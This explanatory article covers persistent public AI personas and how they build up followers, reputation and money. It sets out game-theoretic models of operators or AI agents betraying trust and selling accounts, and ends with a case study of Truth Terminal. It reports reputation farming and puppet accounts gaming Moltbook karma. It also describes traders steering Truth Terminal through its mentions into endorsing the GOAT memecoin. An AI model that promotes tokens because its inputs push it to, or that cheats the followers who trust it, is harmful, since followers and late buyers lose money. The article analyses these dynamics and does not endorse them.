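# Public AI personas that build up followers, reputation and trust

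## What is a persistent public AI persona?

Aitana López is an AI-generated character that looks like a pink-haired Spanish woman in her twenties. Its Instagram account had more than 300,000 followers in June 2026, according to *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026). The Clueless, an agency in Barcelona, launched the account in 2023 and earns money from it.

A persistent public AI persona is a named character that appears in public, has all or most of its words produced by an AI model, and stays recognisable from one month to the next. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, holds its passwords and pays its costs. Personas differ in autonomy, which is the extent to which they act without a human selecting, prompting or approving their actions. The character Aitana López has very little autonomy and is a borderline case. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera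 (2025) explain in *The Influence Evolution* that AI models make the pictures, but agency staff plan everything the character appears to do. An AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it post or send code over many steps, can have much more autonomy.

Automated accounts with invented names were posting on Twitter by the early 2010s, most of them run by simple scripts. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) dates the modern virtual influencer to 23 April 2016, when Miquela (usually "Lil Miquela"), a computer-generated young woman, first posted on Instagram. Its makers did not explain what it was until April 2018, when a staged "hack" revealed that Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, had created it. Each picture of such a character needed a 3D artist until about 2023, when generative image models took over most of that work. By then language models could also draft the captions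 and replies, and in September 2023 Meta launched 28 AI characters. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a language-model account on X, became famous through a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token based on a joke. OpenClaw, open-source software released in November 2025, let ordinary users run a persistent agent on their own machines, and Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for such agents, opened in January 2026. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

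### Model, memory, account and operator

When people say that a persona posted something, "persona" covers four things. A model generates the text. Stored memory and instructions specify which character the model should write as and what has happened so far. Software sends them with each request because a language model on its own keeps nothing between sessions. A public account holds the name, the old posts and the followers. The operator chooses the model, can rewrite the instructions and controls the account.

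Suppose a persona named Fern posts gardening advice every morning. In March its operator switches to a cheaper model and keeps the old character description. In April she rewrites the description so that Fern stops recommending peat. In June she changes the account's handle, and in August she sells the persona to a seed company. A reader who comes for the tomato tips has been following Fern through all of these changes.

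Each of these changes has a real counterpart. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, a persistent agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Ada's identity is stored entirely in files outside the model: a specification document, and memories of earlier sessions that software retrieves and inserts at each call. Since the model's weights do not change, the design does not depend on a particular model, though another model with the same files might write differently enough for a regular reader to notice. Many agents on Moltbook fetch a checklist of instructions from the platform's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) identified six changes to the platform's instruction files within 40 days. Some of these changes shifted the agents' behaviour at once, while the accounts kept their names and scores.

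A persona's handle and owner can also change. Jean Phil, an AI-generated Frenchman with a pageboy haircut and a checked suit, gained 228,000 Instagram followers in eight days in September 2026. Xataka's *Instagram se ha llenado de influencers creados con IA* reports that the account had changed its username six times and that fans later had to look for the character under yet another handle. Miquela changed owners in October 2021, when the company Dapper Labs bought Brud.

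The parts of a persona are replaceable, but they serve different functions. Imitators copied Jean Phil's look within days, and an English version, Archibald Brown, soon had 110,000 followers. Archibald Brown had to attract those followers itself, because a follower list belongs to an account and copying a persona's look does not transfer it.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything persists beyond these parts. Jonathan Birch holds that the lasting companion in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, because each reply is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and only a textual record connects one reply to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) reply to Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They argue that a character arises between user and model as each predicts the other, not inside any one model, so it can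 continue even if several models take turns producing it. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, not to the model or the hardware.

These arguments concern conversations, so they apply less directly to a public account, since most of its followers read and never reply. But Birch accepts that the textual record persists, and that record already provides much of a public persona's continuity. Continuity here means whatever makes today's persona count as the same one as yesterday's: its name, account, memory, style and operator. In practice, the operator supplies a large part of it.

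Whether an AI has "gained" something depends on what counts as the AI. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model their own identity, notes that an AI could coherently identify with its weights, its persona or its whole model family, and that each choice would give it different things to preserve. One model can write for thousands of personas at once. When one of them gains a follower, the model does not obviously gain anything, and it may have no information that the follower exists.

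### Who writes, who approves, who discloses

Aitana López is an example of the oldest kind of persona, a fictional character that people script and AI renders. According to Rijo, production starts with a written brief that gives the character a name, age, city, backstory and a niche such as fitness. The operator then fine-tunes an image model on reference pictures so that the same face appears in hundreds of posts. A language model may draft captions and replies to direct messages.

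Disclosure, or telling the audience that a persona is an AI, is only partial in this case. The character's Instagram bio reads "virtual soul" and links to the agency, but this is easy to miss. Rubén Cruz, the agency's founder, told an interviewer in 2023 that a well-known Latin American actor had written to ask the character out, though Cruz has an obvious interest in telling that story. Instagram now asks operators to switch on an "AI-generated profile" label, so disclosure still depends on them.

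For other personas, a model writes drafts and a human approves them. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and gave it a newsletter, Claude's Corner, after the model's answers in a "retirement interview" expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promised weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they do not edit the essays and have set a high bar for vetoing them. The newsletter fully discloses its AI authorship, including the model's name, and Anthropic says the essays do not speak for the company.

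The Moltbook account neo_konsi_s2bw is an example of an agent that posts on a schedule. According to its profile, it examines how agents fail, and it wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts that Exame sampled from June to September 2026. Another account, vina, averaged 410 posts a day. Both posted at very regular intervals of about three minutes, far above the platform's public limit of one post per half hour, and Exame could not establish whether they had an exemption. With a schedule like this, a human doesn't need to trigger each post but has still set the agent's goals and topics.

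Everyone on Moltbook presents as an AI, so the worry about disclosure is that a person may be writing as an agent, rather than the usual worry that an AI may be passing as a person. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 175,036 agents there, reports that its data cannot separate autonomous accounts from human-directed or human-operated ones. Readers often cannot tell who is responsible for an agent either. Of the 2.92 million agents registered as of 1 October 2026, the platform listed only 7.3% as verified and linked to a human.

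A scheduled agent on a general social network may or may not identify itself as an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and Rijo takes this to include personas that chat with followers.

### What a persona can accumulate

Besides money, a persona can build up an audience, a reputation and social ties. Researchers can count the traces that all three leave, but these counts are poor measures of them.

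A persona's audience is the people or agents who regularly see its posts. The usual measure is the number of followers. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera put the threshold for a "nano influencer" at 1,000 and for a "mega influencer" at a million. But follower counts can overstate the audience, because operators can buy followers from sellers who control fake accounts, and real people who stop logging in remain on the list.

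Data from Moltbook suggest how large the inactive share of followers could be. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 53,809 agents there that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had fallen silent at least two days before the 40-day collection ended. Any account those agents followed still showed them as followers. Views are a closer measure of attention, and Jean Phil had more than 75 million on Instagram by 1 October, but a view can come from someone who watches a few seconds of a video and never returns.

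Reputation is what others expect of a persona because of its past conduct. Some of it is informal and unrecorded by any platform, such as a reader's sense that an account usually gets its facts right. Some takes the form of a score, such as karma on Moltbook, which is supposed to add up other agents' votes. Two studies reach different conclusions about what karma tracks. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and describes karma as a robust sign of trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 between the same two measures.

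A few extreme accounts can change a figure like this a lot, which may explain part of the gap. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts, and the median agent had one point. They conclude that the top accounts got their karma from outside the normal voting rather than by taking part. Even in the more favourable study, a correlation of 0.43 leaves over four-fifths of the variation in followers unexplained, and popularity is weak evidence of good conduct anyway.

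The voters on Moltbook are mostly bots, and the length of a post, a crude sign of effort, had almost no relation to its upvotes. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found clusters of coordinated puppet accounts and suspected that a small number of operators ran many of the agents. Each additional agent gives its operator another vote. Some accounts openly pursue a high score. For example, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reproduces the profile of ClawdBond, a prominent agent, which says it is "speedrunning Moltbook karma". This comes close to reputation farming, which means producing activity mainly to look trustworthy and using that reputation later.

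Social ties are attachments between a persona and particular people or agents. One measure is reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% reciprocity on Moltbook. An older study of Twitter found 22%, but it counted mutual follows, so the comparison is rough. Another measure is betweenness, how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, the account with the highest betweenness was FinallyOffline, a culture publication. The third highest was Editor-in-Chief, whose profile describes it as FinallyOffline's editorial voice, so these two "agents" look like one enterprise.

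Neither measure captures one-way attachment. A follower who reads a persona's posts every day for a year without ever writing to it has formed some kind of tie, but contributes nothing to reciprocity.

### Why persistence matters

A lasting identity lets others judge an agent by its track record instead of its claims about itself. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Synergy* for agents that work with strangers online, because without identity every interaction starts from zero. Their own system keeps memories, notes and relationships, so they naturally look for continuity inside the agent.

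Much of an agent's track record is stored outside the agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as running a minimal loop with no memory from one session to the next. Even so, the posting agent's karma was the best predictor they tested of whether a post would get a response, and follower count was the second best. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got engagement on 95.8% of their posts, while 59.6% of all posts on the platform received no comment.

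This is a correlation, and not all of the attention was approval, since agents with negative karma also did better than average. But it fits a simple mechanism in which the platform stores the score and the follower list, other accounts respond to them or to the visibility they bring, and the model doesn't need to remember any of it. A human subscriber to Claude's Corner can also open the next essay because they remember last week's. The model has last week's essay only if Anthropic's staff put it in the prompt.

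## How does a good name become a resource?

A karma score or a list of followers is valuable to its holder only if it changes what other people do, for instance if they buy, donate or reply when they would have ignored a stranger. Economists therefore treat a good name as an asset. It brings in income for as long as the holder protects it, but the holder can also sacrifice it for a quick gain by cheating people who trust them.

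### What a betrayal costs

Suppose that readers' trust in Fern, the invented gardening persona, earns the operator $1,000 a month in commission on the seeds and tools Fern recommends. A company then offers the operator $10,000 to have Fern praise a fertiliser that the operator knows is useless. If Fern praises it, readers will find out within weeks and stop buying what Fern recommends.

Let r be what the name earns per period, and G the one-off gain from betrayal on top of that period's normal income. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar next period is worth today. It includes the chance that the account survives. An operator who discounts money by 1% a month and sees a 1% monthly risk of a ban has a δ of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If she stays honest she can expect income worth rδ from the next period, rδ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to rδ/(1−δ). Keeping faith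 pays if

rδ/(1−δ) ≥ G.

If she can start again under a new name and regain her old standing after T periods, a betrayal costs her only the first T terms of that sum, or rδ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ). The figures below illustrate this with r = $1,000 a month and G = $10,000.

| δ | Time to rebuild the name | Loss from betrayal | Does betrayal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Never | $49,000 | No |
| 0.98 | 12 months | about $10,550 | No, narrowly |
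| 0.98 | 2 months | about $1,940 | Yes |
| 0.8 | Never | $4,000 | Yes |

An operator can end up in the last row without any change in her character. If the name can't be rebuilt, the break-even δ is 10/11, or about 0.91. Even a perfectly patient operator would therefore do better to betray her readers once the monthly risk of losing the account passed roughly 9%. A platform that deletes AI accounts unpredictably gives operators less reason to run them honestly.

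### Why anyone should read the past as a guide

The formula assumes that readers punish a betrayal by expecting more of the same. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) examines when that expectation is reasonable. It starts from a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces a possible rival in each of a series of towns, one after another. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market and earn nothing extra, or fight a price war that costs it 1. If the rival stays away, the chain earns *a*, which is more than 1. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will share. The rival in the second-to-last town can work this out, so fighting there would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Rivals therefore enter every town and the chain never fights, although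 intuition suggests that it should fight early to frighten off later rivals.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having rivals think there is a small chance that the chain likes fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate the aggressive kind, because failing to fight even once would permanently reveal that it is ordinary. In their example, even if rivals put the chance at only one in a thousand, they stay away while more than ten towns remain.

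They also found that an ordinary chain gives in to the first rival if its discount factor is below 1/(a+1). Fern's condition gives the same threshold, since setting r = a and G = 1 turns it into δ ≥ 1/(a+1).

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results from a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule such as "always fight". Milgrom and Roberts define a reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. A reputation is worth more, and worth spending more to acquire, when its holder will have many later occasions to use it.

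The assumption that readers are in doubt fits an AI persona well. They can't tell whether Fern's honesty comes from its instructions, the model's training or an operator who is waiting for a better offer. The assumption that the record is public fits less well, because an operator can delete old posts and the fertiliser company makes its offer in private.

Both reputation models fit AI personas least well in assuming that a single player chooses the actions, collects the profits and has a fixed hidden character. For most personas, an AI model chooses the words, while an operator collects the money and can replace the instructions overnight. The incentive to protect the name therefore affects the operator, and it affects the AI model only if training or instructions make that model give weight to the account's future.

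### Cheap names and the price of starting again

Selten's chain store can't reopen under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can start again under a new name. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheaters get 0 each, and a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

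If players must keep their names, a mild rule keeps nearly all play cooperative. Under this rule, everyone cheats anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperates with everyone else. The rule fails once players can change names for free, because a cheat can come back looking like a newcomer. The whole community could instead stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single typing mistake would end cooperation.

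Making newcomers "pay their dues" is a stable arrangement. Veterans may exploit newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, which makes a new name unattractive to a cheat. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. If a tenth leave, the payoff is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Honest newcomers bear the loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

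Dues can take many forms. Among the game-card traders that Friedman and Resnick cite, the person without a record has to send their card first. Dues could also be a fee. In the illustration where Fern's operator can rebuild within two months, an immediate charge of about $8,060 for a new name would raise her loss to the $10,000 she stands to gain. But a charge high enough to deter a wealthy cheat also keeps out honest newcomers who are poor.

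The model's assumption that new names are free is realistic for AI personas on most platforms, but its assumption that each player uses one name at a time is not. An operator can run spare accounts for a year before she needs them, so that they have paid their dues by the time she betrays anyone, which brings T close to zero. Dues that consist of time and effort also deter much less when a language model can write a year of harmless posts for very little money. Reputation farming makes economic sense for both reasons.

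Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier as a remedy. A trusted intermediary checks who someone is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in each community. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary do this without seeing the pseudonym. For AI personas, the limit would have to apply to operators, since one operator can create any number of agents.

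### A model of agents that cheat and start again

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines these ideas in a model of AI agents that sell services, and applies the model mainly to a group of blockchain standards. ERC-8004 gives an agent a public identifier to which customers can attach feedback, ERC-8183 holds a client's payment until an evaluator has judged the work, and x402 lets one program pay another over the web. None of these standards requires the identifier to be traceable to a real person or company.

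In the model, an agent's standing consists of a score, F, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both lie between 0 and 1. Together they determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent, which is zero if either F or M is zero. In each period the agent, or whoever controls it, either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of business, and the agent can spend some of its income on quality to improve its later ratings. An agent that cheats takes a share θ of everything entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost to restart and continues with a damaged standing. Customers or platforms may also demand a stake, a deposit proportional to v that the agent loses if it cheats.

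A better standing never makes the agent's position less valuable, as one would expect of an asset. But it can make cheating more tempting, because customers leave more money with an agent they trust more. If standing changes very slowly and the agent has no stake, the temptation to cheat rises with standing when θ is greater than f/(1−δ).

The condition for Fern gives the same threshold. An honest agent earns r = fv per period and a cheat gains an extra G = (θ−f)v, so v cancels. With the paper's baseline fee (f) of 6% and stealable share (θ) of 70%, the threshold is a δ of about 0.91. Below it, each improvement in the agent's standing adds to the temptation to cheat. The fixed cost of starting again can then keep a small agent honest, but it is trivial for a large one.

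Gatta and colleagues then compare a cheat that must start again under a new name, with almost no score or record, with one that keeps its old name, with a lower score but its maturity largely intact. Forcing a new start generally reduced the range of standings at which cheating was the best choice. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, new names are the loophole, because everyone punishes a cheat who keeps the old one. The models differ because in Gatta and colleagues' version the old name still attracts business after the offence. Social media may be closer to this version, since followers stay with an account unless they take the trouble to unfollow it.

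A stake reduces what a cheating agent can keep, but it also ties up money that an honest agent could have used elsewhere. If tying up a dollar costs more than 1−δ per period, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. In the limiting case where honest work does not change an agent's standing, and under the paper's restrictions on costs, a larger stake still never makes cheating the better choice at a standing where it wasn't already. Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake lowers the quality they choose to provide. A high score also lowers quality, because the agent has less to gain from improving it, but a longer record raises quality.

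To check the simple formulas, Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer. The formulas worked well when each period's feedback had a weight of 0.001 in the agent's standing, but became steadily less accurate as that weight rose to 0.2. The result about temptation therefore applies to personas whose reputations build up slowly, but may not apply to one that becomes famous in a week.

The model's parameters are illustrative and were not estimated from any market. Its ratings include no luck or fake reviews, and agents with several identities are left to later work. It also assumes that the decision-maker maximises lifetime income, which reasonably describes some operators. The model provides no evidence on whether AI agents left to themselves would behave this way.

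### Turning an audience into money

An audience spreads a reputation to more people, but a persona can have either one without the other. A bookkeeping agent with twelve satisfied clients has a good reputation and almost no audience. An account that posts absurd pictures may have a million viewers who wouldn't trust it with money.

Reputations and audiences also grow differently. A persona builds a reputation by keeping promises, and each kept promise adds a little less to a long record than to a short one. An audience tends to grow fastest when it is already large, because existing followers pass posts on to strangers, ranking systems favour posts that are already getting reactions, and newcomers often take a high follower count as a recommendation. If one follower in twenty brings in another each month, an account with 1,000 followers gains 50 in a month and an account with 100,000 gains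 5,000, even if their posts are equally good. Jean Phil's eight-day rise shows that a persona can also build an audience from nothing.

An operator can make money from an audience in several ways, which depend on trust to different degrees. Donations depend on affection or amusement, and one rich admirer can matter more than thousands of ordinary followers, as with Truth Terminal. Sponsors pay mainly for reach, so an advertisement can be worth buying even if followers don't trust the persona very much, though a run of bad products will use up whatever trust there is. Subscriptions need the fewest people. Earning $1,000 a month takes 200 subscribers at $5 each, which is 0.2% of an audience of 100,000, but they have to keep finding the posts worth paying for.

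The operator, or sometimes a fan, creates a cryptocurrency token named after the persona, keeps part of the supply and sells it while attention is pushing the price up. People who buy late lose money if attention fades.

In the earlier condition, subscriptions and repeat sponsorship raise r, the steady income that a betrayal would put at risk. A token mostly raises G, because it turns expected future attention into a sum its holder can take today. The same followers can therefore give an operator a reason to behave well or to cheat them, depending on how she earns money from them. Either way, the money goes to whoever controls the bank account or crypto wallet, which for most personas is the operator.

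### Selling the account, replacing the model

When Fern's operator sold the persona to a seed company, the buyer was paying for future income from readers who had not agreed to the change and may not have noticed it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) analyses this kind of sale. In its model, a firm's only asset is its name, which summarises its reputation, and customers can't observe a change of owner. Under these conditions, names can always be sold, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. Customers therefore can't treat a good name as proof that its current owner is good. A later version, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), shows that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

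The assumption that people can't see when ownership changes fits AI personas unusually well. When a shop is sold, customers see new people behind the counter, but an owner can sell a persona by handing over a password. If the platform forbids such sales, the buyer and seller have another reason to keep the sale quiet.

In the earlier illustrative figures, whether an honest buyer can outbid a dishonest one depends on δ. With δ at 0.98, an honest buyer could pay up to $49,000 for Fern's future income, far more than the account is worth to a dishonest buyer who plans one $10,000 betrayal. With δ at 0.8, the honest buyer could pay only $4,000, and the dishonest buyer could pay more than twice that. Accounts that are likely to disappear soon should therefore tend to end up with the people most willing to exploit them.

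Announcing the sale would not necessarily destroy the name's value. In Hakenes and Peitz's (2004) model, owners have to retire and sell their firms, and customers can see the sale. In equilibrium the customers believe that the new owner is good too, and they stay. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, likewise finds that consumers can keep trusting a respected name after seeing it sold. Neither model shows whether followers who were fond of a particular character would behave like customers of a firm.

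Economists disagree about whether a market in names makes sellers more honest. It may do so because an owner who is about to leave has no future income to protect, but does have a resale price. In a model by Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, each owner holds a name for a single period. Honouring customers' trust earns the owner 1, and abusing it earns 2 but makes the name unsaleable. Owners therefore stay honest as long as the name sells for more than 1. Filipovich (2000), however, shows in several model economies that trade in names does not improve outcomes and can make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire but face lower returns on their reputation while they are working.

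If the buyer gets the account without the instructions and stored memories, whatever replies next to a regular correspondent will have no record of their earlier exchanges, and only the correspondent will remember the relationship.

Replacing the model does a different kind of damage. Friedman and Resnick distinguish between reputation as a signal of skill and reputation as a motive for behaving well. An operator who keeps the account but switches to a cheaper model has the same motive as before, because she still loses the same income if readers leave. But the old posts are evidence of the previous model's skill, not the new one's. If the model that took over Fern in March gets planting dates wrong, readers who learned to trust the earlier advice will probably follow the new dates too, at least until they see bad results.

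## What happened with Truth Terminal?

Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, created the X persona Truth Terminal in 2024. In its first four months, it received $50,000 in bitcoin from a famous investor, and a token named after one of its jokes reached a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Headline writers called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Ayrey approved its posts and held the log-ins throughout.

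### From two chatbots to one persona

In March 2024 Ayrey wrote a script that put two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus into conversation and told them to explore freely. On 19 March he opened a website, Infinite Backrooms, to publish the conversations. There were 9,000 in total, according to a 2025 profile of him in Pirate Wires. In one of them the two models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey liked the joke, and in April he published a paper, co-authored with Claude, about it and the religions that language models might invent.

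Ayrey then trained a second model. He told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a clone of himself to talk to Claude, but that a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which he had said something that made Claude refuse. The result resembled a crude, attention-seeking teenage version of him. Accounts of the base model and training data differ slightly. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the case from dated posts, describes a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the paper and about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations. *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* (Siwei Guai Guai, July 2024) names the base version of Llama 3 and mentions large amounts of Ayrey's personal dialogue. On either account, Ayrey's data was full of goatse, which is an ordinary explanation for the persona's fixation on it.

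Truth Terminal's first post on X, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* reports that the post had only 40 likes four months later, when the account was already famous.

### The grant

On 8 July Ayrey posted the model's answer to the question of what it would do with $5 million. Its plans included a laboratory for "existential hope" and a film about the "goatse singularity". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared the post with the words "FREE @truth_terminal".

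The persona then negotiated with Andreessen in public. It first joked about buying him, then posted that the two were discussing its own purchase and release. Andreessen offered a donation instead of an investment, and the persona replied with a budget. It asked for a computer of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve, part of which would go to its creator as a stipend. It also proposed a token that only people who had engaged with the persona could buy.

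Andreessen agreed to a single grant of $50,000. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, gives the sum as 0.86643115 bitcoin. He reports that whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of it through a series of other wallets. The model had no evident way to do that itself. Protos argues in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of an autonomous machine.

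### Did the following attract Andreessen?

Andreessen's $50,000 grant does not seem to be a case of followers turning into money, because Pirate Wires places him among the persona's first few dozen followers. A widely quoted line by the persona gives it 8,500 followers, but that line also mentions the grant, so the model wrote it later, after the money had been promised.

Pirate Wires also reports that the account gained 8,000 followers in its first week online, the same week as the negotiation. But it dates the account to July, and the first post went up on 17 June, three weeks before the grant. The "first week" may be the week Andreessen began talking about the account publicly, which would explain the sudden growth, though nobody has published the daily follower counts needed to check this.

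Other accounts disagree about how obscure the persona was before Andreessen engaged with it. BeInCrypto describes the project as relatively unnoticed until then. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, written the day after the grant, reports that its following had already grown steadily among AI enthusiasts and accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Both could be true if the account had a small, well-connected readership. Most likely, a few interested people brought the persona to Andreessen's attention, and his attention then brought it a larger following.

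So in early July, the persona had little except one rich reader who found it amusing. The grant then gave newspapers a story to tell about it, and by mid-October Ettinger counted 63,400 followers. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported 113,000 later that month, and by 2025 Pirate Wires reported about 250,000.

### The token

The persona kept joking about goatse for three months. According to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, people replied to the persona hoping to qualify for a possible official token, but they slowly lost interest.

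The reconstruction gives times for what happened next but no time zone. At 10:11 in the evening of 10 October, the persona posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. By 11:17 a user had replied with a link to a new memecoin of that name (ticker GOAT). Someone had made it on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token in minutes. At 1:16 in the morning Ayrey asked the persona whether it endorsed the coin and whether it would buy any. Twelve minutes later it replied that it endorsed the coin.

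Ayrey attributes the coin to someone else, and *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) attributes it to "an anonymous developer". The popular story is wrong in saying that an AI launched its own currency.

The endorsement was also prompted. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the persona into discussing it, because attention would raise the value of their holdings. A language model that reads its own mentions is easy to steer this way, because when most of the messages it reads are about a coin, its most likely continuation is too. Ayrey noticed this at the time, and wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model offered him promoted a coin.

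### How attention became money

GOAT's market value began at about $4,000 and had reached $19 million when Squiffs wrote. It passed $150 million by 14 October and $225 million a day later, and eventually peaked at about $1.3 billion.

The persona grew richer in a different way, through gifts of tokens. A trader who owns a large amount of an obscure token can advertise it by sending some to the persona's public wallet, at almost no cost. If the persona then mentions the token, or other traders see that it holds some, more people may buy it, which raises the value of the trader's remaining tokens.

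Suppose a trader holds ten million tokens worth a hundredth of a cent each, or $1,000. She sends the persona one million of them, worth $100. If the persona's mention of the token raises the price tenfold, her remaining nine million are worth $9,000 and the persona's gift is worth $1,000. Other traders see this and send tokens of their own, and each success encourages more gifts. The persona's wallet grows both from new gifts and from rises in the price of tokens it already holds.

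The persona's posts sometimes moved prices. According to the reconstruction, a token called Russell rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement on 21 October. This is a single case, picked because the price rose, and such tokens often move as much without an endorsement. The rise of GOAT is stronger evidence, although within days press coverage and the story of the AI millionaire were also pushing its price up.

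According to Pirate Wires, scammers and fans later made thousands of tokens in the persona's honour and donated many of them. One token, Fartcoin, was named after another of the persona's jokes and reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

### What the figures measure

Reports of the persona's wealth mixed up three quantities. The token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The wallet's paper value is the same price multiplied by the number of tokens the persona held. The third quantity is the money someone received by selling tokens.

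| Quantity | Figure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin grant | about $50,000 | July 2024 |
| Market value of GOAT | over $250 million | mid-October 2024 |
| Paper value of the wallet | just under $500,000 | the same evening |
| Peak market value of GOAT | about $1.3 billion | later |

The wallet was worth about 0.2% of the token's total market value on the evening for which Ettinger gives both figures. This is consistent with Blockworks' estimate that Ayrey and the persona together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts. Viral posts that credited the AI with $150 million had mistaken the market value of all the tokens for the value of the AI's holdings.

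The market value overstates what holders could have received by selling. It is based on the latest price, which may come from a small purchase. A memecoin has no earnings to support its price, so a holder who sells a large amount pushes the price down with each sale. Even 0.3% of the supply might have been hard to sell without alarming other traders, who were watching the persona's wallet and would have seen a sale as a withdrawn endorsement.

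The grant is the only sum in the table that was received as money. Pirate Wires calls the persona a multi-millionaire and supposes that Ayrey became a millionaire too, but gives no record of sales. None of these accounts gives the amount, if anything, that anyone made by selling the gifts.

Other people made most of the gains and losses. Those who bought GOAT on 10 October and sold near the peak made a fortune from the people who bought it from them.

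### What Ayrey did

Ayrey played a larger part than the headlines suggested. The model generated several continuations, which he calls branches. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Agnew that he selected among the branches, picked out the salient parts and steered towards whatever was new. In July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", and Siwei Guai Guai and Blockworks report that he approved posts before they appeared.

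Some sources describe the model as more independent. The reconstruction describes software that let the model issue a posting command and says that it posted autonomously from 17 June. Ayrey said in October that he had the account's log-ins but did not post to it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both copies of the goatse image. These statements are compatible if the model wrote every post and issued the command, while Ayrey decided which commands went through. In a note drafted on 20 October and preserved by the Birdwatch Archive (2024), an X user similarly described a semi-autonomous bot that writes the content and a human creator who curates and posts it.

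Selecting outputs this way can matter as much as writing them. If a model generates ten continuations and a person with a good sense of humour publishes the best one, the character will seem much funnier and more consistent than the model would be alone. Readers may also attribute the person's persistence to the character. Blockworks speculated that Ayrey had nudged the persona towards Andreessen in the first place.

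Ayrey also controlled everything the persona owned, and he could change its code or switch it off. On the weekend before Ettinger's article, he was still planning to let the model see its wallet balance. As news spread that an AI was getting rich, the model probably had no information about its balance except what people told it on X.

### Who was persuading whom?

Ayrey told Agnew that the model "has persuaded me — through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" to act on its behalf, and he does not describe himself as its puppeteer. He was also unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas that made strangers create coins, or the whole arrangement in which he chose the branches.

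This argument has some merit. Ayrey set up an account, a wallet and eventually a legal body for the character after the model generated requests for such things, and he might not have done so for a duller model. But a novelist can be moved to finish a book by a character she invented and still own the royalties. The requests also came from training data that Ayrey had assembled and branches that he had picked, so his own tastes were indirectly influencing him.

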